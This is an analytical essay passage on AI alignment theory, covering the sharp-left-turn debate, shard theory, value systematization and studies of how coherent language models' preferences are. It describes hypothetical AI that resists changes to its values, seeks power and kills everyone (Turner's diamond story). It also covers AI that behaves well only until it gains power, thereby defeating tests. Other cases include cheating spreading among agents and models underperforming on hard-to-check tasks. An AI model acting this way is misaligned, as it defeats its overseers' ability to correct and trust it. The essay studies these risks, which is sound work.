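Yudkowsky and Soares have one real example of a sharp left turn. Natural selection favoured apes with high inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success at passing on copies of their genes, including through relatives. The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment those drives were enough to pass on their genes. Humans later became able to understand fitness and plan for it, but they didn't make it their goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the dispute, points out that people who explicitly wanted fitness would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

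According to Byrnes's summary, Katja Grace and Jacob Cannell deny that this was a failure, since humans haven't gone extinct, most still want some children, and their descendants may settle the universe. Evolution had no intentions, so there is no fact about whether these outcomes would have satisfied it.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the example of human evolution is useless for predicting AI, because the leap in human abilities and the neglect of fitness both had causes that AI training lacks. He attributes the leap to culture, which let people pass on what they knew. Nearly everything other animals learn dies with them. If a human brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what the brain learns, knowledge grows about 100,000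 times faster than through genes alone. AI developers have no similar gain left to make, because they already put their computing power into one long training run rather than millions of short-lived learners.

Pope also denies that people neglect genetic fitness because old values failed in a new setting. He argues that modern people learn their desires from scratch as they grow up in the modern world, so ancient and modern humans are separate training runs on different data. Developers can also intervene when an AI begins to learn the wrong desires, which evolution couldn't do with people.

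Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, also stresses that language models, unlike early humans, have the relevant concepts before training shapes their motives. Many people now understand fitness and still don't pursue it, though this may be because they learn about it long after most of their desires have formed. Still, having a concept early doesn't guarantee that it guides behaviour, as BERT's reliance on matching words showed.

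These objections make the analogy weak evidence about AI. They weaken the six-step argument less, because it doesn't mention evolution and could be right even if human history is a poor guide.

### Judging outcomes and bringing them about

Pope argued on AXRP that values already extend much further than abilities. Nobody can yet name the first 20 proteins needed to build molecular machines out of biological ones, but anyone can say that those machines shouldn't take people apart.

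Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, gives five reasons to expect the same of AI:

- Developers often make a reward model by adding a small component to a large model. Judging therefore seems to need little extra training.
- A judge can deal with uncertainty by assuming the worst. A system that has to achieve something can't avoid every uncertain step.
- Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one, and many other problems seem to be similar.
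- People rarely get into trouble by mistaking bad situations for good ones. More often they don't know what they want or can't get it.
- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, well before they can bring it about.

He adds that models learn about human values almost for free, because people write about them so much.

These are good reasons to expect a system to judge a described outcome well, but judging a plan is harder and can take much of the ability needed to make it. Anyone can say that molecular machines shouldn't take people apart, but only someone who understands the proteins can say whether a particular sequence would produce machines that take people apart. Pope's example also has an unusually easy answer, unlike the question "How many mourners should receive the treatment?" It would be safer for a system to assume the worst whenever it was unsure, but it would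 then lose many of the benefits of its new abilities, like the humans in Conitzer's story who helped ants only in ways ants understood.

Pope replied on AXRP that difficulty in judging work also holds abilities back. The rules of chess determine who has won, so a system can play itself and train on its better games indefinitely, but no such rule scores a design for molecular machines. He argued that where people can't tell good work from bad, training can't favor the good work. If a system gets better by running experiments, people can use the same results to judge its plans.

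Daniel Filan objected that some ways of thinking help in every science, so a system can become better at learning from any data it meets. Pope accepted this but said the system would still need data from each field. Learning to edit genes, for example, didn't teach anyone to build molecular machines. Both points seem right, but they don't show that human judgement will keep up. A system that learns more than people do from the same experiments could still produce plans that people can't assess.

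Pope also had informal evidence that judgement improves as models become more capable. He told several OpenAI models that they were considering experimental brain surgery on someone and had simulated the patient's reaction. The simulated patient would never have agreed to the surgery beforehand, but afterwards was delighted and urged them to operate on the real person. Two early models recommended going ahead. A later one suggested checking with experts, and GPT-4 treated the extreme change in preferences as a warning. Pope doubted that OpenAI had trained the models on such questions. This was a small test of models from 2023 and earlier, and it measured only what they said, but the case is much like the treatment that ends grief.

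### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. What people value is a fact about the world, and a system that gets it wrong will make bad predictions about what they buy, vote for and complain about. The first step of Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument implies that feedback from the world will correct such mistakes. They worry instead that the system won't act on what it knows about people's values.

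Soares said in 2022 that he wouldn't be reassured if models learned to answer moral questions as well as any others. He noted that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make a more intelligent chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger drive for the sake of fitness. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* likewise denies that the main obstacle is confusion about what trainers want. Yudkowsky and Soares can agree with Millidge's conclusion that advanced AI is unlikely to misunderstand human values.

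| Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The world corrects false beliefs | Knowledge, including knowledge of what people value |
| General competence carries over to new fields | Knowledge and skill |
| Judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about | Knowledge |
| Models learn human values from text | Knowledge |
| Models have moral concepts before developers reward them | Knowledge that could become a motive |
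| The world doesn't correct values | Motivation |
| Almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown | Motivation |

The claims about knowledge support optimism only if training connects a system's decisions to what it knows. Suppose the hospital planner cares about what patients would want if they understood its plans, and it discovers that elderly patients mind losing family visits more than they mind long journeys. Here the world does improve the system's behaviour, because its value refers to something it can learn more about. A planner that cares about patients' approval could use the same discovery to write a more persuasive announcement. The third step of the argument is therefore much less worrying for a system that already wants what people want. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* accepts that a model could have such a desire, but points out that developers would first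 have to instil it cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's decisions.

Pope thinks this is fairly easy. He said on AXRP that a model doesn't have to copy every human value, as long as it wants to go on being a good AI. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "always be honest" is simpler than "be honest unless this person won't notice". Filan answered that "do whatever people rate highly" is simple too. Pope agreed that training favours highly rated behaviour, but he expected a model to repeat the kinds of thinking that had earned good ratings, not to seize control of the ratings.

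The later experiments with o3 give Filan's worry some support, because graders' wishes increasingly influenced the model during reinforcement learning. Millidge concedes that he doesn't fully understand how training instils values, and that a system optimising directly against a much weaker judge could find the judge's blind spots. These are large concessions, because the disagreement with Soares is mostly about motivation.

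### Learning without people

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how much a system learns by itself. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. Byrnes attributes this progress to the ability to generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build on them. Using these abilities, humanity went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains.

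Selecting good ideas is easiest when something outside the system can check whether they work. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero could teach itself chess because the rules define checkmate, and programs called proof assistants can check formal proofs in mathematics. Moral philosophy and military strategy have no equivalent check. People make progress in those fields partly through what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together, which can improve with practice. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of data, so Byrnes thinks Pope overlooks discernment in treating experimental data as the main limit on AI.

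Such learning is a problem for values because each round gives the system new concepts and options. Byrnes illustrates this by replacing evolution with an imaginary designer, Ev, who built human brains 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted humans to have high genetic fitness, so she gave them an aversion to pain, a taste for sugar and a liking for novelty, and checked that these worked in Africa at the time. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. People still have the drives she gave them, but satisfy them in ways she never pictured.

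Ev is closer to an AI developer than evolution is, because she chose her rewards deliberately and tested them. Pope's point about separate training runs matters less here, since an AI that keeps learning from a world it has changed is training on new data too. But one reader replied that developers tell AI far more than Ev told humans, through case law, philosophy books and written rules of conduct. Another argued that values attached to concepts should carry over better than values attached to tastes and other sensations. Byrnes answered the first reader that existing models can't settle the question, because they haven't yet gone through the change he worries about.

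A simple calculation shows why repeated learning matters. Suppose each round adds 1 unit of error to a system's beliefs and 1 unit to its values. If *e*<sub>*t*</sub> is the total error after *t* rounds and *c* is the share of existing error that something corrects in each round, then

*e*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 − *c*) × *e*<sub>*t*</sub> + 1

If the world corrects a fifth of the errors in beliefs (*c* = 0.2), the total levels off at 5 units. Errors in values reach 100 units after 100 rounds if nothing corrects them (*c* = 0), or about 10 if they point in random directions and partly cancel out. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate that values can stay on course if people supply the missing correction or if each round adds almost no error.

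Byrnes considers three grounds for optimism. One is that people may stay involved at every step, judging each new option as it appears. People mostly used AI this way when he wrote. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* said that people could still oversee the models of its day by reading what the models had done, sometimes with another model's help. Byrnes doubts that this will last, because people will want AI that makes research ten times faster or replaces researchers entirely, and he thinks such AI will have to learn without human involvement. It would therefore need a solution to alignment before people could rely on it to find one.

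Another hope is that a system's good motives will survive its learning, so that it applies its inventiveness to the problem it was given, such as protein folding, rather than to finding strange new ways of satisfying its own desires. Byrnes asks what would keep its inventiveness within those limits. Soares has argued that this kind of learning requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reinterpret its goals. Byrnes is undecided and thinks this step is neither safe by default nor doomed.

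He also doubts that obedience would be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, though he thinks the risks of this research far exceed its benefits. An AI that just does what people want won't stop them. To talk them out of it, an AI would need good judgement that doesn't come from their current preferences. This is a serious problem with what obedient AI would achieve, but it is no reason to expect AI to stop obeying.

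Finally, developers may do better than Ev, who failed to make humans want fitness itself. They might attach an AI's motives directly to a concept such as human flourishing, then examine its internals to see whether this had worked. Byrnes thinks such plans have some chance of success. But if the system doesn't accept later correction, its motives have to hold through unlimited rounds of learning, including any ontological shifts, which has no precedent. He leans towards pessimism but says he doesn't know. He also mentions giving AI human-like social drives and accepting whatever it comes to want, much as people accept that the next generation will make its own choices.

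### How far AI had come by late 2026

In his 2025 review, Byrnes wrote that no released model had all three abilities to any significant degree. The models mainly lacked selection that accumulates. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and scientists can leave it out of the next textbook. A released model could revise its ideas within a conversation, but the revision didn't change its permanent knowledge.

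He also remarked that AI hadn't yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. That changed in May 2026, when OpenAI's reasoning model solved a famous open problem, which must have required generating many ideas and choosing among them. But a proof either works or doesn't, and Byrnes had already singled out mathematics as a field where AI could improve without people.

AI can now build on its own results to some extent. In the Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents, a proof checker judged the agents' work and a shared library let them reuse one another's methods. The group therefore had a small version of all three abilities, but cheating spread through the library along with sound methods.

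Individual models can learn after release in a limited way. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that memory features are already widely used, while changing a model's weights after release is still being researched. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects models to become quite good at learning on the job over 2026 and 2027 by making better use of stored notes. It also shows that models can select the wrong notes, with an example in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored.

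*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that learning through the weights may soon follow. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Fields where results can't be reliably checked are a harder test. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models barely seem to try at conceptual and writing tasks where success is very hard to check. It discusses Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Byrnes's claim now looks too strong for mathematics, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it still holds in ethics or strategy. Those fields matter more here because a system working in them has to decide what counts as a good result.

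Byrnes still thought in February 2026 that language models fell short. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), he argues that an AI can achieve impressive things either by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about a desired result. He thinks language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, which is why they mostly share people's restraint. But he argues that imitation can't take them far beyond human knowledge, so developers will eventually rely on search, in language models or another kind of AI. Unless someone finds a way to prevent it, he expects an AI that works this way to be ruthless. It could turn "it's good if the human is happy" into a plan to drug people, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

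In the discussion that followed, Byrnes proposed a test in which millions of language models would be sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they made anything like humanity's scientific progress. He thinks current language models could never do it. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would compound, and if they kept whatever achieved results, the pursuit of results would gradually replace what they had learned from human writing.

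A reader objected that humans made this progress themselves without all becoming ruthless, because social instincts shape the results they pursue. A model that imitated people well enough might learn their restraint along with their methods of discovery. Byrnes answered that models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that would carry over to an entirely new subject. The reader still thought developers would probably produce ruthless systems by accident unless they were very skilled or very lucky.

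OpenAI's May 2026 result makes it harder to believe that language models get almost everything from imitation, because the problem was open and the model had no solution to copy. Imitation may take models further than Byrnes thought, in which case human-like motives may extend further too. Or reinforcement learning may now supply much of their ability, in which case his worry already applies to language models.

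Pope and Byrnes disagree less about this kind of learning than the rest of their dispute suggests. Pope expects alignment methods to keep working after most technical advances. He listed eight such methods and eleven recent advances, including better training schedules and ways to spread training over many processors, and expected none of the advances to conflict disastrously with any of the methods. But he considered it riskier for AI to keep refining its own training data, because models get their values mostly from data, and repeated feedback could shift those values until they were no longer compatible with people's.

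He still thought this was manageable, arguing that training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations. The discovery of emergent misalignment two years later showed that training can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) adds that many alignment techniques assume a model that no longer changes. If a model keeps learning after release, its developers will have to keep checking its values for as long as people use it.

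## What happens to a mixture of values when a system examines and changes itself

A system that keeps learning will eventually learn about itself. It might notice that it puts patients first in conversation but budgets first when it plans, and decide it can't keep doing both. Reflection is a system's reasoning about its own values, including whether to keep, merge or change them. A human-aligned shard could activate reliably and have a sound concept of human good, yet still lose its influence during reflection because the system decides to discard it.

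### From a first reward to a stable set of values

Turner's 2022 story about an AI that learns to value diamonds follows a mixture of values as the AI examines and changes itself. He chose diamonds to avoid specifying what people want. The training counts as a success if the AI makes a great many diamonds, even if it kills everyone. Turner invented the details and didn't think advanced AI would arrive this way. He wanted to show that ordinary training methods could plausibly produce a value that lasts.

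The AI starts as a network that has learned to predict many kinds of data, so it already has a concept of a diamond. It learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Then the trainers reward it for approaching diamonds. Since the network already has the concept, the easiest change to it is something like "if a diamond is near, go to it". To keep the AI from learning "go to shiny things" instead, the trainers sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, some chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise the AI for approaching the substitute. The AI doesn't yet know that anyone is training it, so it can't fake good behaviour, and each correction changes its actual inclinations.

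After walking to a diamond, the AI moves on to harder tasks that also end at one, such as winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes. Solving mazes also strengthens a maze-solving shard, but every task strengthens the diamond shard. The trainers also offer gambles, penalising the AI for taking two diamonds for certain and rewarding it for taking a 50% chance of five. This teaches it to prefer the option with more diamonds on average (2.5 rather than 2).

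The AI comes to understand itself because it has to predict its own future. Turner imagines wanting pretzels only when there is a bag of them nearby. If he didn't know this about himself, he would wrongly predict that he could walk past the bag without eating any. In the same way, the AI learns which situations activate which shards, and later how training changes them. The diamond shard can then bid against changes to the AI itself. An update that made the AI care less about diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so the AI tries to prevent this value drift, which is a change in a system's values through further training, learning or self-modification.

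An AI that changes itself has its own alignment problem, which is to keep its values from shifting as it changes. Seeking power helps with almost any task, so training keeps strengthening a power-seeking shard. New surroundings might activate the shards in different proportions, and one shard might steer the AI toward rewriting the others. But unlike a person, the AI can save copies of itself, test an update on an isolated copy, and go back to an earlier version if its values have shifted.

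In the story, the AI takes over the world's server farms, kills everyone and keeps improving itself. Its shards then make a values handshake, a bargain that merges conflicting shards into a single, more consistent set of preferences. For example, one shard might favour looking at some nearby diamonds while another favours collecting 100 distant ones before the chance disappears. Collecting first and looking afterwards satisfies both shards, so both support a rule to act in that order. The bargain ends in a utility function, which scores every outcome and guides the AI in all situations.

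The diamond shard dominates the result, but other shards last too. The power-seeking shard is active in most situations. Shards for reward and for playing and winning games also remain, as does one for human approval. The approval shard stayed weak because human approval caused few of the rewards, and it is active mainly around people in settings like those of early training.

A concern with people lasts to the end of the story, but everyone dies anyway. To prevent that outcome, a human-aligned shard would need the diamond shard's advantages. Nearly every rewarded task would have to strengthen it, and it would have to be strong before the system understood its own training. The second condition is hard to meet with language models, because they learn about training from text before they receive any reward.

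### Soares's objections and Turner's replies

Soares doubted that this training would produce an intelligent system. He argued that rewarding a robot for approaching diamonds produces a robot that approaches diamonds, and that tasks that require thought will also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his curriculum included tasks that require thought and that trainers can put a diamond at the end of any task that demands skill, but he agreed that other shards would form.

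Soares also expected the diamond goal to come out wrong. Instead of wanting diamonds to exist, the AI might value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. Turner asked why it wouldn't value diamonds as well. He conceded that the diamond shard might not form properly, which was one of the main ways he expected the story to fail, but he thought fairly simple measures could plausibly solve this.

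Soares thought that even if an AI had a real diamond shard, the outcome that best satisfied all its accidental goals would probably be a universe full of something other than diamond. Turner couldn't see why this would happen if the diamond shard were strong, since the shard could bid against any merger of values predicted to produce no diamonds. This is a good reply if the shard is active during the merger and its concept of a diamond is sound.

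Another complaint was that Turner had changed the problem. MIRI's original problem was to design an AI that definitely maximises diamonds, even if it needs impossible amounts of computing power, because researchers could learn from a solution how to aim a mind at any target. They would learn much less from an AI that merely makes a lot of diamonds. Turner thought MIRI had chosen a bad problem. He considers a pure maximiser unnatural, and thinks that assuming unlimited computing power encourages designs that search every possible plan, which he regards as basically impossible to align. He added that a method can work before anyone can explain it, as deep learning did for image recognition.

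Soares called niceness and the other shards that the theory's supporters hope for "unnatural". Turner preferred "contingent", because people do develop such values when they have the right history.

### How a system settles its conflicts

Soares's most serious objection is that the result of reflection depends heavily on how the system resolves its internal conflicts. Most people probably couldn't bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand people one after another, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could decide to care about people who aren't in front of them, or decide that people in front of them deserve no more concern than people under a bomb. Either decision would make them consistent, so wanting to be consistent gives them no reason to choose the kinder one.

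The strength of a feeling doesn't determine whether it survives reflection either. Soares imagined someone who loves mocking a rival group and feels only slightly uneasy about it, and said the unease might still win. Turner replied that strong feelings are some evidence of what will last, but that a shard also has to be active during reflection and in many other situations. The love of mockery might lose because kindness and empathy both oppose it. He also thought many conflicts are only about resources. An AI with one shard for diamonds and another for staples could use each comet for the product it suits better. He still called Soares's worry legitimate.

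Suppose a system has a care shard and an expansion shard, which favours acquiring more resources. The care shard has an activation of 1.0 when the system deals directly with people, which happens in a tenth of situations, and 0 otherwise. The expansion shard always has an activation of 0.3. If their bids are otherwise equally strong, the care shard wins when the system is dealing with people and the expansion shard wins the rest of the time. The system then decides to give each shard a fixed weight across all situations.

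If the system weights shards by average activation, care gets 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 and expansion gets 0.3. If it uses peak activation, care gets 1.0 and expansion still gets 0.3. Both rules are reasonable. The average measures how much a shard has mattered over the system's life, while the peak measures how much it matters when the system directly encounters what the shard is about. Someone might defend using the peak by arguing that nobody really understands killing until they have to do it by hand.

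The outcome depends on both the weights and how much each extra unit of resources is worth. Suppose the system has 100 units and gives *x* of them to care and the rest to the other shard. If every unit is worth the same, it maximises *w*<sub>care</sub> × *x* + *w*<sub>exp</sub> × (100 − *x*), so the shard with the larger weight gets everything. If each extra unit is worth less than the last, it might maximise *w*<sub>care</sub> × ln(*x*) + *w*<sub>exp</sub> × ln(100 − *x*), which divides the resources in proportion to the weights.

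| Weighting rule | Weight of care | Weight of expansion | Care's share if every unit is worth the same | Care's share if further units are worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0% | 25% |
| Peak activation | 1.0 | 0.3 | 100% | 77% |

The same two shards can therefore leave care with any share from none to all. The average also depends on what work the system does. If it moves from a clinic to running a power grid and deals with people directly in only one situation in a thousand, care's average falls to 0.001, while its peak stays at 1.0.

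The system also has to choose between the rules. If it reflects alone, care is inactive, so only the expansion shard influences the choice, and the average serves that shard better. Turner's handshake likewise involves only the shards that are active at the time. Care would influence the choice if the system had learned to respond to the thought of people coming to harm, because a rule that neglects people would then activate it. Turner listed this as an open question, asking how trainers could connect a shard to the system's picture of itself so that other shards don't remove it. He thought this looked harder than getting the shard to form.

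### Why planning shards may displace reflexes

A shard that takes part in planning has an advantage over one that works as a reflex. For example, a fear of spiders can overwhelm someone when a spider is in the room, but it may do nothing to stop them from booking therapy to get rid of it. Their wish to go camping can influence them on both occasions. A planning shard can respond to situations that haven't happened yet, steer the system away from situations that would activate a rival shard, and support plans to change the system itself. It also tends to get more reward in unfamiliar tasks, where a fixed response often fails.

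This favours shards that can plan ahead, whatever their goals. An expansion shard that plans could displace a reflexive discomfort at the sight of suffering, but a care shard that can foresee a famine and work to prevent it could equally displace a habit of pleasing whoever is talking. A developer who wants care to last should therefore reward the system for making plans that help people as well as for responding kindly.

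It is less clear how reflexes turn into planners. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complained that supporters of shard theory were so determined to reject the picture of a rational maximiser that they ignored how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Another critic said that the theory starts with simple reflexes and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, without explaining how the shards became rational. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap.

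### From many values to a few

In *Value systematization*, Ngo argues that an agent systematises its values when it comes to see them as examples of something simpler and broader. Scientists do this with beliefs, as when they recognised Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Utilitarians do it with morality when they replace many separate intuitions with a concern for total welfare. According to Ngo, the process balances simplicity against conservatism, which means preserving the agent's existing values.

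A system that examines its own values can lose one that nobody tried to remove. Ngo's example is someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts to lie whenever lying is useful. An AI might start with acceptable values such as curiosity, or dubious ones such as stockpiling resources, and combine them into "gaining power over the world". It could also combine obedience and human morality into "doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions", which sounds much better. Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict or detect which of these is happening, so he doubts arguments that use shards to show that the risk from AI is very low.

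The AI's values may also change only after it gains power. Ngo compares the AI to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. Tests run before the AI gains power would then find the old values, because the AI would still have them.

Ngo doesn't expect the process to run to its extreme, in which an AI cares only about some tiny molecular pattern, because such a goal would appal the AI's earlier self. Artificial networks are also less constrained by space than brains, so they have less need for simple values. And a superintelligence would still have concepts at many scales, so "human flourishing" might be almost as simple for it as a molecular pattern. Ngo also describes an opposite process, in which values get narrower. An AI that wants resources in general, and then trains where money is the only resource, may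 end up wanting only money. Narrowing might even help people, because an AI that behaves well only to further some hidden goal could lose that goal if it rarely affects what the AI does.

*Value Formation*, by Thane Ruthenis, describes the mechanics in more detail. Training first produces a collection of simple learned responses, much like early shards, and later adds a general problem-solver. At first the problem-solver serves these responses. But they contain knowledge that is missing from the world model, so it studies them to work out what each was for, and then pursues those purposes directly. Later it compiles these many narrow goals into a few general ones. Ruthenis imagines a boy from a wealthy family who loves silk pillows and expensive cars. As an adult he decides that he really values signs of high status, so he would happily swap the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

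When two goals conflict, the stronger one normally wins, and a goal that always loses eventually stops influencing what the system does. The system can sometimes preserve the weaker goal by splitting it into parts that it can satisfy without the conflict. For example, a smoker who wants to be healthy might discover that the urge to smoke combines a wish to relax with a wish to look cool, and satisfy both with a stylish fidget toy.

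The order in which a system meets situations also affects the values it settles on. Suppose someone likes looking at spiders, likes reading about them, and panics when one is close, all with equal strength. In a country with few spiders they rarely panic, so they conclude that they like spiders. After moving somewhere full of them, they may decide that they like spiders from a distance, or they may treat the panic as an exception and suppress it. If they had grown up there, they might have found spiders interesting but frightening. Two copies of an AI could diverge in the same way if they met the same situations in a different order, so testing one copy might not reveal much about the other.

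Ruthenis suggests that a system whose weights never change may be less vulnerable to this. Its original responses remain, so it can undo a bad merger and try again. In people, the merged value gets reinforced in its own right while the originals fade. A model that keeps learning after release would presumably be more like people in this respect, and its mistakes about its own values would be harder to reverse.

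Ruthenis's main worry about human-aligned shards is that "keep humanity around" might be replaceable. Someone walking through a forest tenses up when they hear rustling behind them. Once they realise that this reaction protects them from attack, they can ignore it where there are no predators. An AI might similarly decide that its concern for people serves some broader principle, such as there being happy minds, and that other minds would serve the principle better. A reader pointed out that the broader value would still have to produce good behaviour in ordinary cases, because training had selected for that. Ruthenis answered that a system needn't keep respecting those cases once it has reinterpreted them and training no longer controls it.

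A shard has some protection if it can interfere with how the system merges its values. Ruthenis's example is a person who refuses to accept any line of thought that ends in hating their friends. This person may be less consistent than a thoroughgoing utilitarian, but they are harder to argue into betrayal. Developers might try to give a care shard the same kind of veto. The veto would need to cover reinterpretation as well as removal, since otherwise the system could keep the word "care" and change what it means.

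### Whether a system would want simpler values

A critic who had once proposed a model much like Ngo's objected that an agent has no reason to make this trade. If it values three things and finds a single principle behind them, it still values the three things, and the principle is at most a convenient shortcut. An agent that loves Alice and Bob and is planning on a world scale might aim for a stronger economy, but only for their sake. On this view, people shift from particular loyalties to abstract causes because they forget what the shortcut was for, a mistake that a well-designed mind wouldn't make.

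Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to keep. People who follow moral rules may say that it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, that it is wrong to push someone in front of the trolley, and that using a lever is morally no different from using one's hands. These claims can't all be right, so at least one has to change. He expects capable minds to have ways of noticing and correcting the parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

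The critic seems right that Alice and Bob, as particular people, need no definition, but Ngo is right that new options can make values such as consent and welfare ambiguous. Even so, a system that notices an ambiguity doesn't have to replace all its values with one principle. Another commenter compared moral judgement to expertise in chess, where the rules that good players follow get finer and pick up more exceptions with experience. A system could settle a conflict between honesty and kindness by adding a special case, and keep both values. Ngo said that we shouldn't want human values to be either completely systematised or all preserved unchanged, and that identifying the right amount of systematising would probably require a theory of mind and morality that nobody has yet.

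### Whether a mixture can be stable without a single utility function

A system can avoid being exploited through its preferences without ranking every outcome. The usual argument for a single utility function is that a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it began, with less money. But suppose a system accepts a change only if it is better for care or expansion and worse for neither. Its changes can never lead back to where it started, because that would mean reversing a gain for one of the shards. The system still has no single ranking, since it keeps what it has whenever a change would help one shard and harm the other.

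When each shard can block any option that lowers its own score, the system misses some good deals. For example, one opportunity might lower care's score by 1 point and raise expansion's by 3, while a later one does the reverse. The care shard would block the first and the expansion shard the second, although accepting both would leave each shard 2 points better off. To get this benefit, the shards have to commit to the pair in advance, a kind of bargain that Turner calls a values handshake. If they keep bargaining until no further deal could help both, the agreed policy maximises some weighted sum of their scores, provided that the options include gambles.

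The cryptographer Wei Dai pressed Turner on whether shards would end up maximising a utility function. Turner described an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds and daydreams about dogs while at work, which is bad for both goals. Its shards would push it to resolve such conflicts, and he accepted that a wide range of such agents would settle into maximising a utility function. But he saw this function as a tool that the agent would adopt to serve its shards, so it wouldn't adopt one that it could foresee would fill the universe with dog-like squiggles. He also thought that the agent wouldn't spend much effort working out a policy for strange situations it didn't expect to meet.

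Dai asked why the agent wouldn't go all the way to an explicit utility function, which would prevent such conflicts in unforeseen situations too and make it easier to merge with similar agents. He also raised three dangers. The shards might not be clever enough to avoid picking a bad function. They might pick one that suits them and not humans, since an AI's shards won't have the same strengths as ours. And competition might force AIs to become more like maximisers before they were ready, just as people struggle to stop their own AI race.

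A stable mixture without a single utility function therefore seems possible, though a system that can bargain with itself has a reason to move towards a single function. Whether it does may not matter much for people, because a single function can still contain many values, as in the example where care got 25% of the resources and expansion got the rest. How much weight the function gives to people's interests matters more, as does whether the system left anything out when it wrote those interests down. Turner's point about effort also suggests a risk, since if shards bargain only over situations they expect, their old conflicts will remain in the situations they don't.

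### How consistent current models are

Evidence about how consistent AI values have become so far comes mostly from language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models repeated choices between pairs from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted each outcome *x* with an average utility *μ<sub>x</sub>* and a variance *σ<sub>x</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, so that

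Pr(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*<sup>2</sup> + *σ<sub>y</sub>*<sup>2</sup>))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better. Circular preferences occurred in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. The values themselves could be alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

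In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model is coherent, a better version should never do worse than a lesser one against the same unrelated outcome. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this condition, although the models ranked the versions correctly 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly.

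Larger models didn't reliably do better. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3% of the time and the full GPT-5.4 only 58.6%. Reasoning raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model, more than doubling the smallest model's from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. The test is strict, because one small dip fails a whole sequence, and most sequences did rise overall. The variation between subjects is more worrying. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% for outcomes about life and species but only 39% for personal freedom, one of the things a human-aligned shard is supposed to protect.

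A model's consistent ranking of outcomes may also have little effect on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that utilities fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94.4% of their new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges chose the texts written for highly ranked outcomes only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could write better when directly asked to make an effort, and judges chose those texts 76.8% of the time.

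Harmful causes did make a difference, as texts written for them won only 40.5% of the time against texts written for no stated cause. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject. Shard theory would predict this pattern, in which influences reinforced by training affect the work but questionnaire answers don't. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly finds that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty describe its later actions much better than its stated preferences do.

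Inconsistency also affects systems that try to serve people by predicting what they want. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models give numerical estimates of how much a person would value various flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. A system that merged its values around "what this person wants" would be relying on an unreliable estimate, even for choices as simple as booking a hotel.

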